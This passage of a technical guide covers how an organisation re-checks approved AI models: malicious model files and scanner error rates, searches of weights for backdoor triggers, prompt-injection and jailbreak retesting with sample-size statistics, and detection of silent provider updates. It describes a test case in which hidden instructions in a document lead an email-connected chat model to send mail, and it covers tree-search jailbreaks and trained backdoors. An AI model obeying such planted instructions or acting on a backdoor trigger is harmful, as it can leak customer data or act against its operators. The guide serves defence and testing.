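The company could also look up other people's scans. By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Hugging Face has continued to grow, and hosted more than 1.8 million models by July 2025, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

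Guardian flags any file that could run code when loaded, whatever the code does, because attackers can make malicious code look harmless. This policy is cautious, but it leaves customers to work out which findings matter.

Protect AI's results appear in Insights DB, the database that the Adelaide researchers used to find flagged models still in use. The database labels each model safe, unsafe or suspicious. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains that anyone can dispute a label or report a threat the scanner missed. Since labels can change, the insurance company should save the label and the date it checked.

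The label also has to be for the version the company uses. Protect AI's *mishig / temp-model*, the Insights DB page for a small test repository, lists ten versions, three of them marked "Never scanned". One test repository doesn't show how common such gaps are, but a company that pinned a model to an old commit could easily assume that the newest version's result applied to its own.

Qin and colleagues measured missing results on a larger scale. They found 9,544 files that used pickle in popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them (7.2%). The researchers inspected those 685 files and found nothing malicious, but the company should still treat a missing result as "unknown" and run its own scan.

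Scan results may disagree. JFrog warns that its scanner, which checks Hugging Face every few hours, flags some models that Hugging Face does not, and vice versa. Because JFrog's scanner also assesses whether the code is harmful, it may clear a file that Guardian would label suspicious. The company needs to know what each scanner's labels mean before deciding which result to trust.

A clean result is least reliable soon after a model appears. A model uploaded to Hugging Face in March 2026 contained a reverse shell, which gives an attacker a command line on the victim's computer. Ali and Case (2026) report in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that users downloaded it 108 times in three days while none of the platform's scanners flagged it. The uploader presented it as a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes, so checking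 its size would have raised suspicion. An organisation that approved it in those three days would have had a clean scan result on record. Re-scanning new arrivals after a week or two would give developers time to update the scanners, although it can't undo what the file did when it first loaded.

### How often scanners are wrong

Two recent studies measured the errors of several scanners. Ali and Case tested them only on a collection that Kellas and colleagues had assembled, with 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues added files to that collection to make PickleBench, which has 92 malicious and 959 harmless files. A dash means the study did not test that scanner.

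| Scanner | Malicious files missed, Ali and Case | Harmless files flagged, Ali and Case | Malicious files missed, Qin and colleagues | Harmless files flagged, Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 5 of 84 (6.0%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelAudit | 2 of 84 (2.4%) | 91 of 252 (36.1%) | – | – |
| Fickling | 82 of 84 (97.6%) | 252 of 252 (100%) | 1.2% | 99.5% |
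| DITTO | – | – | 0% | 0.7% |
| ModelShield | 37 of 84 (44.0%) | 0 of 252 (0%) | – | – |

The studies count failed scans differently. Ali and Case count a malicious file as missed if the scanner could not read it. Qin and colleagues calculate their rates only from files that the scanner finished, which makes ModelScan look better because it finished just 79.3% of them. An organisation that treated the unfinished files as clean would have a much higher miss rate than 8.4%.

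This difference does not explain the figures for Fickling. Ali and Case report that it could not read PyTorch's archive formats, but Qin and colleagues report that it finished scanning 98.9% of their files, which included the same collection. They may have used different versions or settings. Both teams report that Fickling flagged nearly every harmless file, so its alarms alone would not help the company choose which models to examine.

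PickleScan's false-alarm rate also depends heavily on which files it scans. It flagged 6.3% of the harmless files in the original collection but 28.7% of those in PickleBench, which included hundreds of files for which Hugging Face had no scan result. The insurance company could find out its own rate by scanning its current models before it automates any decisions based on the results.

New rules can cause false alarms. Some of ModelAudit's 91 false alarms came from a rule that wrongly matched ordinary weights. The rule was meant to detect CVE-2026-24747, the second flaw in PyTorch's restrictive loading option. A company that re-scanned its models after ModelAudit added it might have suspended several sound models unless someone checked the findings first.

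Unlike the other tools, Ali and Case's ModelShield loads and runs each model in a separate process and monitors what the process tries to do through the operating system, such as opening a password file or connecting to another computer. It raised no false alarms because it reports only harmful actions, but it can't detect an attack that doesn't happen during the test. Of its 37 misses, 23 were files that ran without doing anything harmful, 9 needed software or an operating system that the test machine lacked, 4 were broken, and 1 was a harmless file with the wrong label, a mistake that Qin and colleagues also noticed. ModelShield's miss rate is therefore lower than 44% if the company counts only files that would do damage, but an attacker could still evade it with code that waits for a particular date or input.

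Each research team found that its own tool had the lowest false-alarm rate, so an independent test would be useful. The studies also used few malicious samples, some of which researchers had made to demonstrate attacks.

Ali and Case also scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, of which ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because the researchers chose the 41 models from its detections, so it scores 100% by definition.

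They partly corrected for this by running the other four scanners on 10,000 of the models. Between them, the scanners flagged 565, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 8 of these were malicious. ModelShield had detected 5 of the 8. A reviewer would have had to examine about 70 flagged models for each malicious one. The insurance company would probably find an even smaller share of malicious models among those it had already approved, since its earlier scans should have removed the obvious cases.

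### Flaws in the scanners themselves

Scanners can have CVE records of their own. CVE-2025-46417, published on 24 April 2025, describes a flaw in PickleScan, whose denylist left out one of Python's networking modules. A malicious file could use that module to send data to an attacker without triggering an alarm. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46417* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists all versions before 0.0.25 as affected and gives a severity of 7.5 under version 3 of the scoring system and 6.8 under version 4. The record classes the flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs (GCVE, 2025).

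A company that found this record by re-matching would upgrade PickleScan, but upgrading doesn't update the old scan results. Any pickle file that passed an earlier version could contain the attack. The company should search its registry for files scanned with PickleScan versions before 0.0.25 and re-scan them. If the registry stored only "passed", without the scanner version, the company would have to re-scan every pickle file.

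This kind of mistake is hard to eliminate because Python and its libraries contain so many functions an attacker could misuse. Kellas and colleagues examined the nine malicious files that ModelScan missed. Five used functions that were not on its denylist, three loaded further content while running, and one had a structure that made the scanner stop reading early. A longer denylist would help only with the first five.

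Scanners also fail when they look for the instructions in a different place than the software that loads the model does. Ali and Case tried 29 published ways of hiding malicious code, including unusual packaging and less familiar functions, and no static scanner detected all of them. ModelShield detected them all because the code behaved the same way once it ran. Qin and colleagues avoid part of the problem by letting the real framework open the file and intercepting the pickle instructions before anything runs.

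For the insurance company, these results favour using two scanners that work differently, because a second denylist scanner may have many of the same gaps as the first. A tool that watches the model run would add more coverage, though it takes longer for each model. The company should run such a tool on an isolated machine, since it lets any malicious code start.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

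The company can avoid most of this uncertainty by using a format that does not run code, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file stores the model's weights but has no instructions for importing or calling functions. Loading software reads the weights into memory and gets the model's structure from elsewhere. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure, partly because independent auditors have examined it.

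To convert the complaints classifier, an engineer would load the pickle file once on an isolated machine and save its weights as safetensors. The company would need to record the new file as a new version and confirm that it sorts letters as the old one did. After that, new rules about dangerous pickle functions would no longer apply to the classifier.

The company must also remove the old file. Kellas and colleagues found that developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version beside it for older software. Some developers also publish a fine-tuned language model as safetensors with a separate pickle file for the training settings. Approving the whole repository would also approve those pickle files, and a program might load one by mistake.

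Even after its weights are converted to another format, a model repository can still contain Python loading code or a chat template with hidden instructions. Some scanners skip these files. In February 2025, HiddenLayer's scanner stopped trying to scan common types of supporting file, including Python scripts and JSON settings. The next month's release added a rule for instructions in `config.json` that load code from elsewhere. A "clean" result for a repository may therefore mean only that the scanner found nothing in the file types it supports.

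Harmful behaviour can also be in the weights. Nathanson and colleagues list unsafe loading separately from altered weights and backdoors because a check for one does not cover the others. Safetensors removes only the risk of unsafe loading. The weights of a backdoored model look like ordinary numbers, and converting the model to Safetensors copies the backdoor exactly.

Scanners can detect one kind of backdoor by examining the model file. Some formats, such as ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, store both the model's weights and the sequence of calculations it performs. An attacker can add a calculation that changes the answer when a trigger appears in the input. HiddenLayer has had rules for suspicious structures in ONNX files since October 2024, and Protect AI later added detection for TensorFlow. These rules would not find a backdoor trained into the weights, because the sequence of calculations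 would be the same as in a clean model.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

To look for a trained backdoor, the company has to run the model. But it does not know the trigger phrase, and testers are unlikely to type it by chance.

In 2026, Microsoft researchers published a method called Trigger in the Haystack that tries to recover the phrase from the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* summarises how it works. An attacker usually creates a backdoor by training the model on examples that contain the trigger, and a language model may memorise some of its training examples. The method proceeds in three steps:

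1. It gets the model to generate text, in the hope that some of the memorised examples will appear.
2. It looks for strings of text that recur in the output. These are the candidate triggers.
3. It ranks the candidates by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the internal values that determine how much each token influences the others.

The searcher can use the method without retraining the model or knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. The company could try it on the staff chat model, whose weights it has, but not on the hosted summariser, because the provider does not give customers access to the model's attention values.

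In one of Microsoft's tests, the backdoor made the model write insecure code. According to the same summary, the method recovered a working trigger in most of the six models. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers, such as a particular phrase, and is not guaranteed to work. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore phrases close to the trigger.

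A separate team tested the method's first step on a harder case. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning (2026)*, the backdoor responded to messages that showed an obsession with Harry Potter, with no fixed phrase. The researchers generated 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it was not obsessive enough to set off the backdoor. With only one relevant text, there is no recurring string to find. The test covered a single model, and the Microsoft method does not mainly target this kind of trigger, so the result does not show how well the method finds fixed phrases.

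Other researchers have tried to detect when a backdoor becomes active instead of searching for its trigger. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal values. In controlled experiments, probes separated normal from backdoored behaviour with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that a probe may fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade detection.

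If the company searches the staff chat model for a backdoor trigger and finds none, it should record the method, its version and the number of texts generated. It should record the result as "no trigger found" rather than "no backdoor", because the search could have missed a trigger. The company might repeat the search when a better method appears, even if the model's file has not changed.

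## Testing model behaviour again

A scanner cannot find a jailbreak or a prompt injection in the staff chat model's file, because the attack is in the text the model receives. If the provider of the hosted summariser changes it without notice, the company can only detect the change in the summaries. In all these cases, the company has to run the model again and check what it does.

### Turning a disclosure into a test case

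Suppose a researcher reports that chat models with access to email will follow instructions hidden in the footnotes of a document. The IT department has connected the staff chat model to the claims database and to email, so the report could apply to it. The company could try the researcher's example, but the model might resist that wording and obey a slightly different one. It should test the attack family, meaning all the attacks that use the same method. Before the run, the company could write down the following plan:

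| Part of the test | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and setting | File hash `41c7…`, image 4, with claims search and email switched on |
| Attack family | Instructions hidden in a document that an employee asks the model to summarise |
| Inputs | 300 different documents, with the instructions worded and placed differently in each |
| Success criterion | The model tries to send an email to the address in the hidden instructions |
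| Trials | 300, one for each document |
| Limit | No successes |

The test should run on a copy of the system with invented customers and a mailbox that sends nothing.

The success criterion is simple here because the software logs every email. For a jailbreak, a judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and the result can depend on how strict the judge is. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. Five AI models from different companies then judged each apparent success. When Franco required four of the five to agree, attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 (8.19%) than against Opus 4.8 (5.76%). When one vote was enough, Opus 4.8 had the higher rate (10.39% against 9.91%). A company that chose its criterion after seeing these results could make either model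 look safer.

A simple check for refusals is also unreliable. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's open-weight Gemma models, found that counting every answer except a refusal as a success overstated the harmful success rate by a factor of two to three. Franco found the opposite problem in a small sample he read himself. About a fifth of the confirmed successes opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark before giving the harmful content. A judge therefore has to read the whole answer.

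### Why old tests do not reveal new attacks

The company could notice a change in the model or its setting by re-running the 500 jailbreak prompts from its original approval, but this would not reveal a new kind of attack.

In Franco's study, the choice of attack made a large difference. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8. Franco also used a tree search, in which an attacking model tries several versions of a request, reads the answers and develops the most promising versions. The tree search succeeded for 8.52% of the requests against the same model. A company that tested only the fixed disguises would have recorded an almost perfect score.

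The Gemma researchers evolved new attacks against each generation of the model and tried them on the other generations. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the harmful attacks carried over. At most 2.8% carried over to Gemma 4, although attacks evolved against Gemma 4 itself succeeded 12.3% of the time. Old attacks may therefore fail against a model only because they were designed for a different one.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends running both a fixed set of tests, so that results are comparable over time, and a new set after each update. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar conclusion from experiments on agent hijacking, in which prompt injection takes control of a model that can use tools. It found that evaluations need to adapt, because testers can find other weaknesses in systems that resist known attacks.

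When the company first tests a model against a new attack family, it has no earlier result to compare. It can still check the first result against the limit in its plan and keep it as the baseline for later runs.

### How many trials are enough

Even if the model ignores the hidden instructions in all 300 documents, the attack might still work occasionally. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

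For any test with no successes, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper bound. The bound is about 5% for 60 trials and about 0.1% for 3,000. If the company allowed one success and kept the 1% bound, it would need 473 trials.

Under a limit of no successes in 300 trials, a model with a true success rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time, even though 0.5% is below the bound. For such a model to pass reliably, the company would need to run more trials and allow some successes.

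The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the company used 30 documents ten times each, a document that caused one failure would probably cause another, so repeats would add less information than new documents. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, the 300 trials would give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to about 5%.

To find out whether a model has become worse since its approval, the company has to compare two runs, which takes more trials. Significance is the false-alarm rate that the company accepts when nothing has changed, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size, usually 80%. For a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, the number of trials in each run is roughly:

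n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. For a rise from 2% to 5%, the formula gives about 585, and a slightly more accurate version gives 588.

| Earlier success rate | Later success rate | Trials in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | About 3,800 |
| 2% | 5% | About 590 |
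| 2% | 10% | About 140 |

With only 200 trials in each run, the company would detect a rise from 2% to 5% about 37% of the time. A finding of "no significant change" from such a small test would be weak evidence that the model was still as safe as before.

### False alarms when testing 300 models

If the company tests all 300 of its own models at 5% significance and none has changed, it should still expect about 15 false alarms. In a two-sided test, about half of them would look like improvements.

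One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A model would then count as changed only if its p-value were below 0.05 ÷ 300, or about 0.00017. The chance of any false alarm among the 300 models would be at most 5%. But the company would need about 1,600 trials in each run, instead of 590, to keep the same chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%.

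The company could instead test the 15 flagged models a second time. At 5% significance, fewer than one of the 15 false alarms should be flagged again. The second test needs new trials of both the approved version and the current one, because if the approved version had a lucky first run, reusing that result would repeat the error. Testing twice also misses more real changes, since a test with 80% power would detect the same change both times only 64% of the time. Running more trials in the second test would reduce the number of missed changes.

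### Attackers who choose their prompts

The 1% bound applies to documents like the 300 that the company tested. An attacker chooses documents deliberately and can keep changing the instructions until the model follows them. Testing another 300 documents from the same template would tighten the bound but would do little to show how the model responds to such an attacker.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. In NIST's hijacking experiments, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for testing models. NIST also helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model.

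An adaptive test, such as Franco's tree search, gives a better idea of the danger, but its result applies only to one attacking program with a fixed number of attempts. The company should record the attacking model and its settings with the result, because a stronger attacker might succeed more often against the same model.

### How safety results change between versions

A newer version of a model can be easier to attack than the one it replaces. Franco used the same requests and judges to compare his three models under two kinds of attack, the tree search and a single attempt at persuasion (such as an appeal to authority). Opus 4.8 is the oldest of the three and Fable 5.1 the newest.

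| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that the model answered | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Fable 5 often returned nothing, which accounts for much of its advantage under tree search. The gap under persuasion remained when Franco left out the unanswered attempts, so they do not explain it. An organisation that had approved Fable 5 and assumed that 5.1 would be at least as safe could have been badly wrong about persuasion. However, 5.1 did better on child-safety requests under tree search, at 5.49% against 10.17% for Fable 5.

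Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. He argues that the direction of the change is sound but its size is uncertain. One of his reasons is that the gap under tree search disappears among answered attempts, but his figures for those attempts are still 9.74% against 12.07%. He has not attacked Fable 5 again with the newer attacker, which would settle the question.

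The Gemma study also found no steady improvement. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Gemma 3 had the highest rate in all three runs of the search, but the researchers caution that three runs per model cannot establish statistical significance.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined how far the security of code written by successive models lagged behind its functionality. For the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, comparing only the first and newest versions would show the gap narrowing and miss that it had widened at the middle stage. The researchers found this widening when they took 50 samples for each task, but not when they took one. A company that adopts every second or third version should therefore test the version it adopts and take several samples for each task.

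Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. The same researchers cite earlier work showing that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety more in some categories than in others. If the company fine-tuned the staff chat model on its own office procedures, it would need to repeat the safety tests and check each category separately, since an average could hide a decline in one of them.

### What providers promise about versions

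For a hosted model, the company also needs to know whether it is still using the version it tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users see. A new safety filter or system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) would count even if the weights stayed the same.

A review of nine providers' public documents and interfaces found that all nine offered version numbers or dated names, and five documented a name that customers could pin to one snapshot. Only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence.

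A model name's format can mislead even specialists about whether the name refers to a fixed snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias, but Anthropic states that names of this form have referred to fixed snapshots since its 4.6 generation. Anthropic also says that if a stable model ID begins to behave differently, the most likely cause is a change to the surrounding infrastructure.

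OpenAI seems to have made a stronger promise. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes what appears to be OpenAI's documentation as saying that the company makes no changes to a pinned model that affect its outputs. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible exception. Its researchers measured an effect in all eight runs with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` in May 2026, but in June the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. They attribute the change to a silent update. This is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because they inferred the cause and a fault in their own software might also produce identical zeros.

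### Detecting silent changes

A hosted model may give different answers to the same question even if nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou's study of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large changes between versions on several tasks, but a single version also gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when they repeated a question.

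*RADE* proposes measuring drift as the share of requests whose outcome changes between two versions, for example from an answer to a refusal. If 40 of 500 requests change, the drift is 8%. That would mean little if 7% of outcomes change when the company runs the same version twice. The measure also misses a summary that states a different claim amount, because the outcome is still an answer, so the company has to check the amounts separately.

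Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a more general test, which compares two collections of answers without needing to know which are correct. For the hosted summariser, it would work as follows:

1. On the day of approval, the company sends 25 prompts ten times each and saves the answers.
2. Later, it sends the same prompts again, with the same settings.
3. For each prompt, it compares pairs of answers and counts the positions at which they have the same character.
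4. It adds the average match among the old answers to the average match among the new ones, and subtracts twice the average match between old and new. A result well above zero suggests a change.
5. It shuffles the old and new answers together many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the model or adding a watermark to its text. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from full-precision to 16-bit weights.

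In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. To limit false alarms, they repeated each test on ten samples and flagged a service only if at least half the tests found a difference. They also used a Bonferroni correction when they combined results from three sets of prompts.

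A flagged service did not necessarily perform worse. The size of the difference was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on coding problems. A positive result for the hosted summariser would therefore be a reason to repeat the test with 200 claim files.

Later researchers have looked for smaller changes at lower cost. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes several customers' requests together, so the researchers compare averages over repeated requests.

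Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered copies of five models. It could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, against $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. They then monitored 189 real services for more than four months. They found nine likely changes among 14 services from Fireworks (2.2 a year for each service) and 11 among 71 services from Chutes (0.8 a year for each service). The method does not show what changed or whether the change matters. It also needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned them.

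*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also uses only the first token of each answer. It includes system prompt changes, compression and further training among the changes a customer may need to detect.

A dishonest provider is harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. A test that sends the single letter "x" every hour would be easy to recognise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that randomly sends some requests to a substitute model. If 5% of requests went to the substitute, about 12 or 13 of 250 test answers would come from it, which might barely change an average.

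*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, checks whether a provider sometimes substitutes another model by looking for individual answers that would be very unlikely from the advertised one. Honest providers also differ in settings such as randomness and default instructions, but these differences tend to shift all the answers together. The researchers report that the method detects low rates of substitution with few requests and limits false alarms across honest providers.

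*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to three "shadow" services, which claim to give access to well-known models. Together, this test and a second method that identifies models by their answers showed that one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions. The researchers caution that passing the test does not certify a service, because the result covers only the answers they sampled.

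The company should read its contract before it automates any of these tests. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined had terms that restricted benchmarking, or that banned competitive uses broadly enough to discourage outside evaluation.

### Retirement notices and time to test a replacement

Providers eventually retire pinned versions, and the company then has to test a replacement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, announcing its retirement on 14 October 2026 and setting the shutdown for 14 January 2027. Software can check for such dates in the `shutdown_date` field of OpenAI's model list.

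Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. It gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, which it will retire on 22 January 2027. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google's cloud service set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models, so their customers cannot rely on Anthropic's schedule.

During the notice period, the company can send the same claim files to both models, as OpenAI recommends. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a compatibility gate, which blocks an update until it meets the customer's limits. This works when the customer decides when to switch, but it can't stop the provider from changing a model while keeping its name.

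The company cannot collect answers from the old model after the shutdown, so it should gather enough beforehand for later comparisons. It should also save the settings, although it may not be able to reuse them. Since the API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic has rejected requests that set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token. A test that depended on a low temperature for repeatable answers would need a new baseline with more trials.

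Companies also need to store their tests somewhere safe. OpenAI has made its evaluation service read-only and plans to close it on 30 November 2026, so a company that kept its test cases only there would have to move them.

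## When to re-assess: fixed cycles, events and expiry dates

Re-matching, re-scanning and re-testing protect the insurance company only if someone does them soon enough after a disclosure. The company can use three rules to decide when to review an approval:

- Under a fixed cycle, it reviews every model at a regular interval, such as once a year.
- Under an event rule, it reviews a model when something specific happens, such as the publication of a matching CVE record.
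- Under an expiry date, an approval ends on a set day unless a reviewer renews it.

A fixed cycle and an expiry date can schedule a review for the same day, but they differ when nobody carries it out. If the person responsible for the complaints classifier leaves and nobody takes over, the classifier keeps its approval under a fixed cycle but loses it under an expiry date.

### How long a flaw can go unnoticed

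Suppose the company approved the classifier on 3 March 2025. The table shows how long each rule would have taken to alert the company to the two later flaws in PyTorch's restrictive loading option.

| Rule | CVE-2025-32434, published 18 April 2025 | CVE-2026-24747, published 27 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review every year | 319 days | 35 days |
| Review every three months | 46 days | 35 days |
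| Event rule with a daily search | About a day | About a day |

The yearly review would have found the second flaw quickly only because the flaw happened to be disclosed shortly before the review. If disclosures arrive at random times and reviews are T apart, the wait until the next review is equally likely to be any length from zero to T, with an average of T/2. For yearly reviews, the average wait is six months.

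Under an event rule, the delay is the time a disclosure takes to reach the company plus the time the company takes to match it to a model. A daily search should find a well-written CVE record within about a day, but someone then has to read the alert. CVE-2025-32434 was published on Good Friday, so in a country where offices close until after Easter Monday, an alert might have gone unread until 22 April.

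Matching a poor record can take weeks, as happened with the SGLang flaw. If the match never succeeds, an event rule alone does not limit how long the model stays in use.

If approvals expire after a year, no model can run for longer than that on the same approval, even if the feed and the search have missed a flaw. Renewal has to include new checks, because a reviewer who only changes the date lets a model with an unnoticed flaw run for another year. The company also needs software to enforce the date. If it stores the date as a tag in MLflow, for example, a program would have to read the tag and block the model from loading after that day.

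### Choosing the length of a cycle

Frequent reviews cost more, while infrequent ones leave flaws unnoticed for longer. A short formula can balance the two. It uses these quantities:

- T is the time between reviews, in years.
- c is the cost of one review.
- r is the number of relevant disclosures per year for the model.
- h is the expected loss from a year of exposure to one disclosed flaw.

The company carries out 1/T reviews a year, which cost c/T. It also faces r disclosures a year, and each goes unnoticed for an average of T/2 years, so the expected loss is r × h × T/2. Adding the two gives the yearly cost:

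yearly cost = c/T + r h T/2

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. To find the lowest total, set the derivative with respect to T to zero:

−c/T² + r h/2 = 0, so T = √(2c ÷ (r h))

These figures are invented. Suppose a review of the complaints classifier costs $2,000, a relevant disclosure appears once every two years (r = 0.5), and a year of exposure costs $128,000 on average (h = $128,000). Then r h is $64,000 and T = √(4,000 ÷ 64,000) = 0.25 years, or three months.

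| Time between reviews | Cost of reviews per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $24,000 | $2,667 | $26,667 |
| 3 months | $8,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| 6 months | $4,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| 12 months | $2,000 | $32,000 | $34,000 |

Reviewing the classifier every three months would cost $16,000 a year in reviews and expected losses combined, compared with $34,000 for a yearly review. At the best interval, the cost of reviews always equals the expected loss.

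The company does not need precise inputs, because the best interval depends on their square roots. If the true loss were $512,000 a year, four times the estimate, the best interval would be six and a half weeks, at a total cost of $32,000. Keeping the three-month cycle would cost $40,000, only 25% more.

By the same formula, cheap automatic checks should run much more often than full reviews. If a re-match cost $1 per model and could find the same disclosures, the best interval would be about two days. A daily search is also a fixed cycle, but its interval is so short that it works like an event rule.

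### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The weakest assumption is that loss grows evenly with time. Attackers may act as soon as a researcher publishes a working demonstration, and a thief could copy the claims database in one night, leaving little further loss to prevent. If the whole loss fell in the first week after disclosure, a three-month cycle would start a review in that week in only about 8% of cases, and a yearly cycle in 2%. The extra reviews would cost $6,000 a year and prevent very little loss, so the company would need a rule that starts a review soon after a disclosure.

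The loss can also start late. If attackers need six months to develop a reliable attack, a review every three months would find the flaw before it caused any damage, provided the company then acted quickly. Monthly reviews would cost more without preventing any more damage.

The formula also assumes that a review finds every relevant flaw already disclosed. If each review had only an 80% chance of finding a given flaw, the average delay would rise from T/2 to three-quarters of T, and the best interval would fall from three months to about two and a half. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the flaw. A reviewer who keeps using the same incomplete component list will keep missing flaws in any library it omits.

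Disclosures sometimes arrive in batches, and their rate can change. Five flaws in SGLang became public on the same day in July 2026, and one review could have considered them all. Counting them as five separate disclosures would make the calculated review interval too short. AI tools that find old flaws in code may also raise the disclosure rate, r, over time. If r doubled, the best interval would fall from three months to about two.

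A single interval for all 300 models would also ignore differences in h. A flaw in the staff chat model could cost far more after the IT department connects the model to the claims database and email. The company could sort its models into a few groups by likely loss and calculate an interval for each group. It should recalculate when a model gains access to new data or tools.

### Combining the three rules

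The main argument for using all three rules is that they fail for different reasons. An event rule misses a flaw that nobody has disclosed, such as a backdoor in the weights or an unannounced change to the hosted summariser. A scheduled review with new tests might find either one. A fixed cycle fails when nobody does the review, and an expiry date makes the missed review visible.

Suppose an event rule catches three-quarters of relevant disclosures for the classifier within two days. The fixed cycle then has to catch only the remaining quarter, or 0.125 disclosures a year. With the same invented costs, the best interval doubles to six months. The yearly costs would be:

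| Cost | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Reviews every six months | $4,000 |
| Loss from disclosures that the event rule misses | $4,000 |
| Reviews started by disclosures (0.375 a year) | $750 |
| Loss during the two-day delay | $263 |
| Total | About $9,000 |

This is about $7,000 less than the three-month cycle on its own, but the calculation leaves out false alarms. If each one led to a full $2,000 review, four a year would cost more than the company saved. An engineer should therefore do a quick check first, such as comparing versions, and begin a full review only if the model still appears to be affected.

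There are good reasons not to apply all three rules strictly. A reviewer may examine the same model twice in a month, once after a disclosure and once for its scheduled review. Expiry dates can also take a sound model out of use while people depend on it. If the company approved most of its models in the same week, their approvals would all end in the same week a year later, and reviewers short of time might renew them without checking. Spreading the expiry dates over the year would help.

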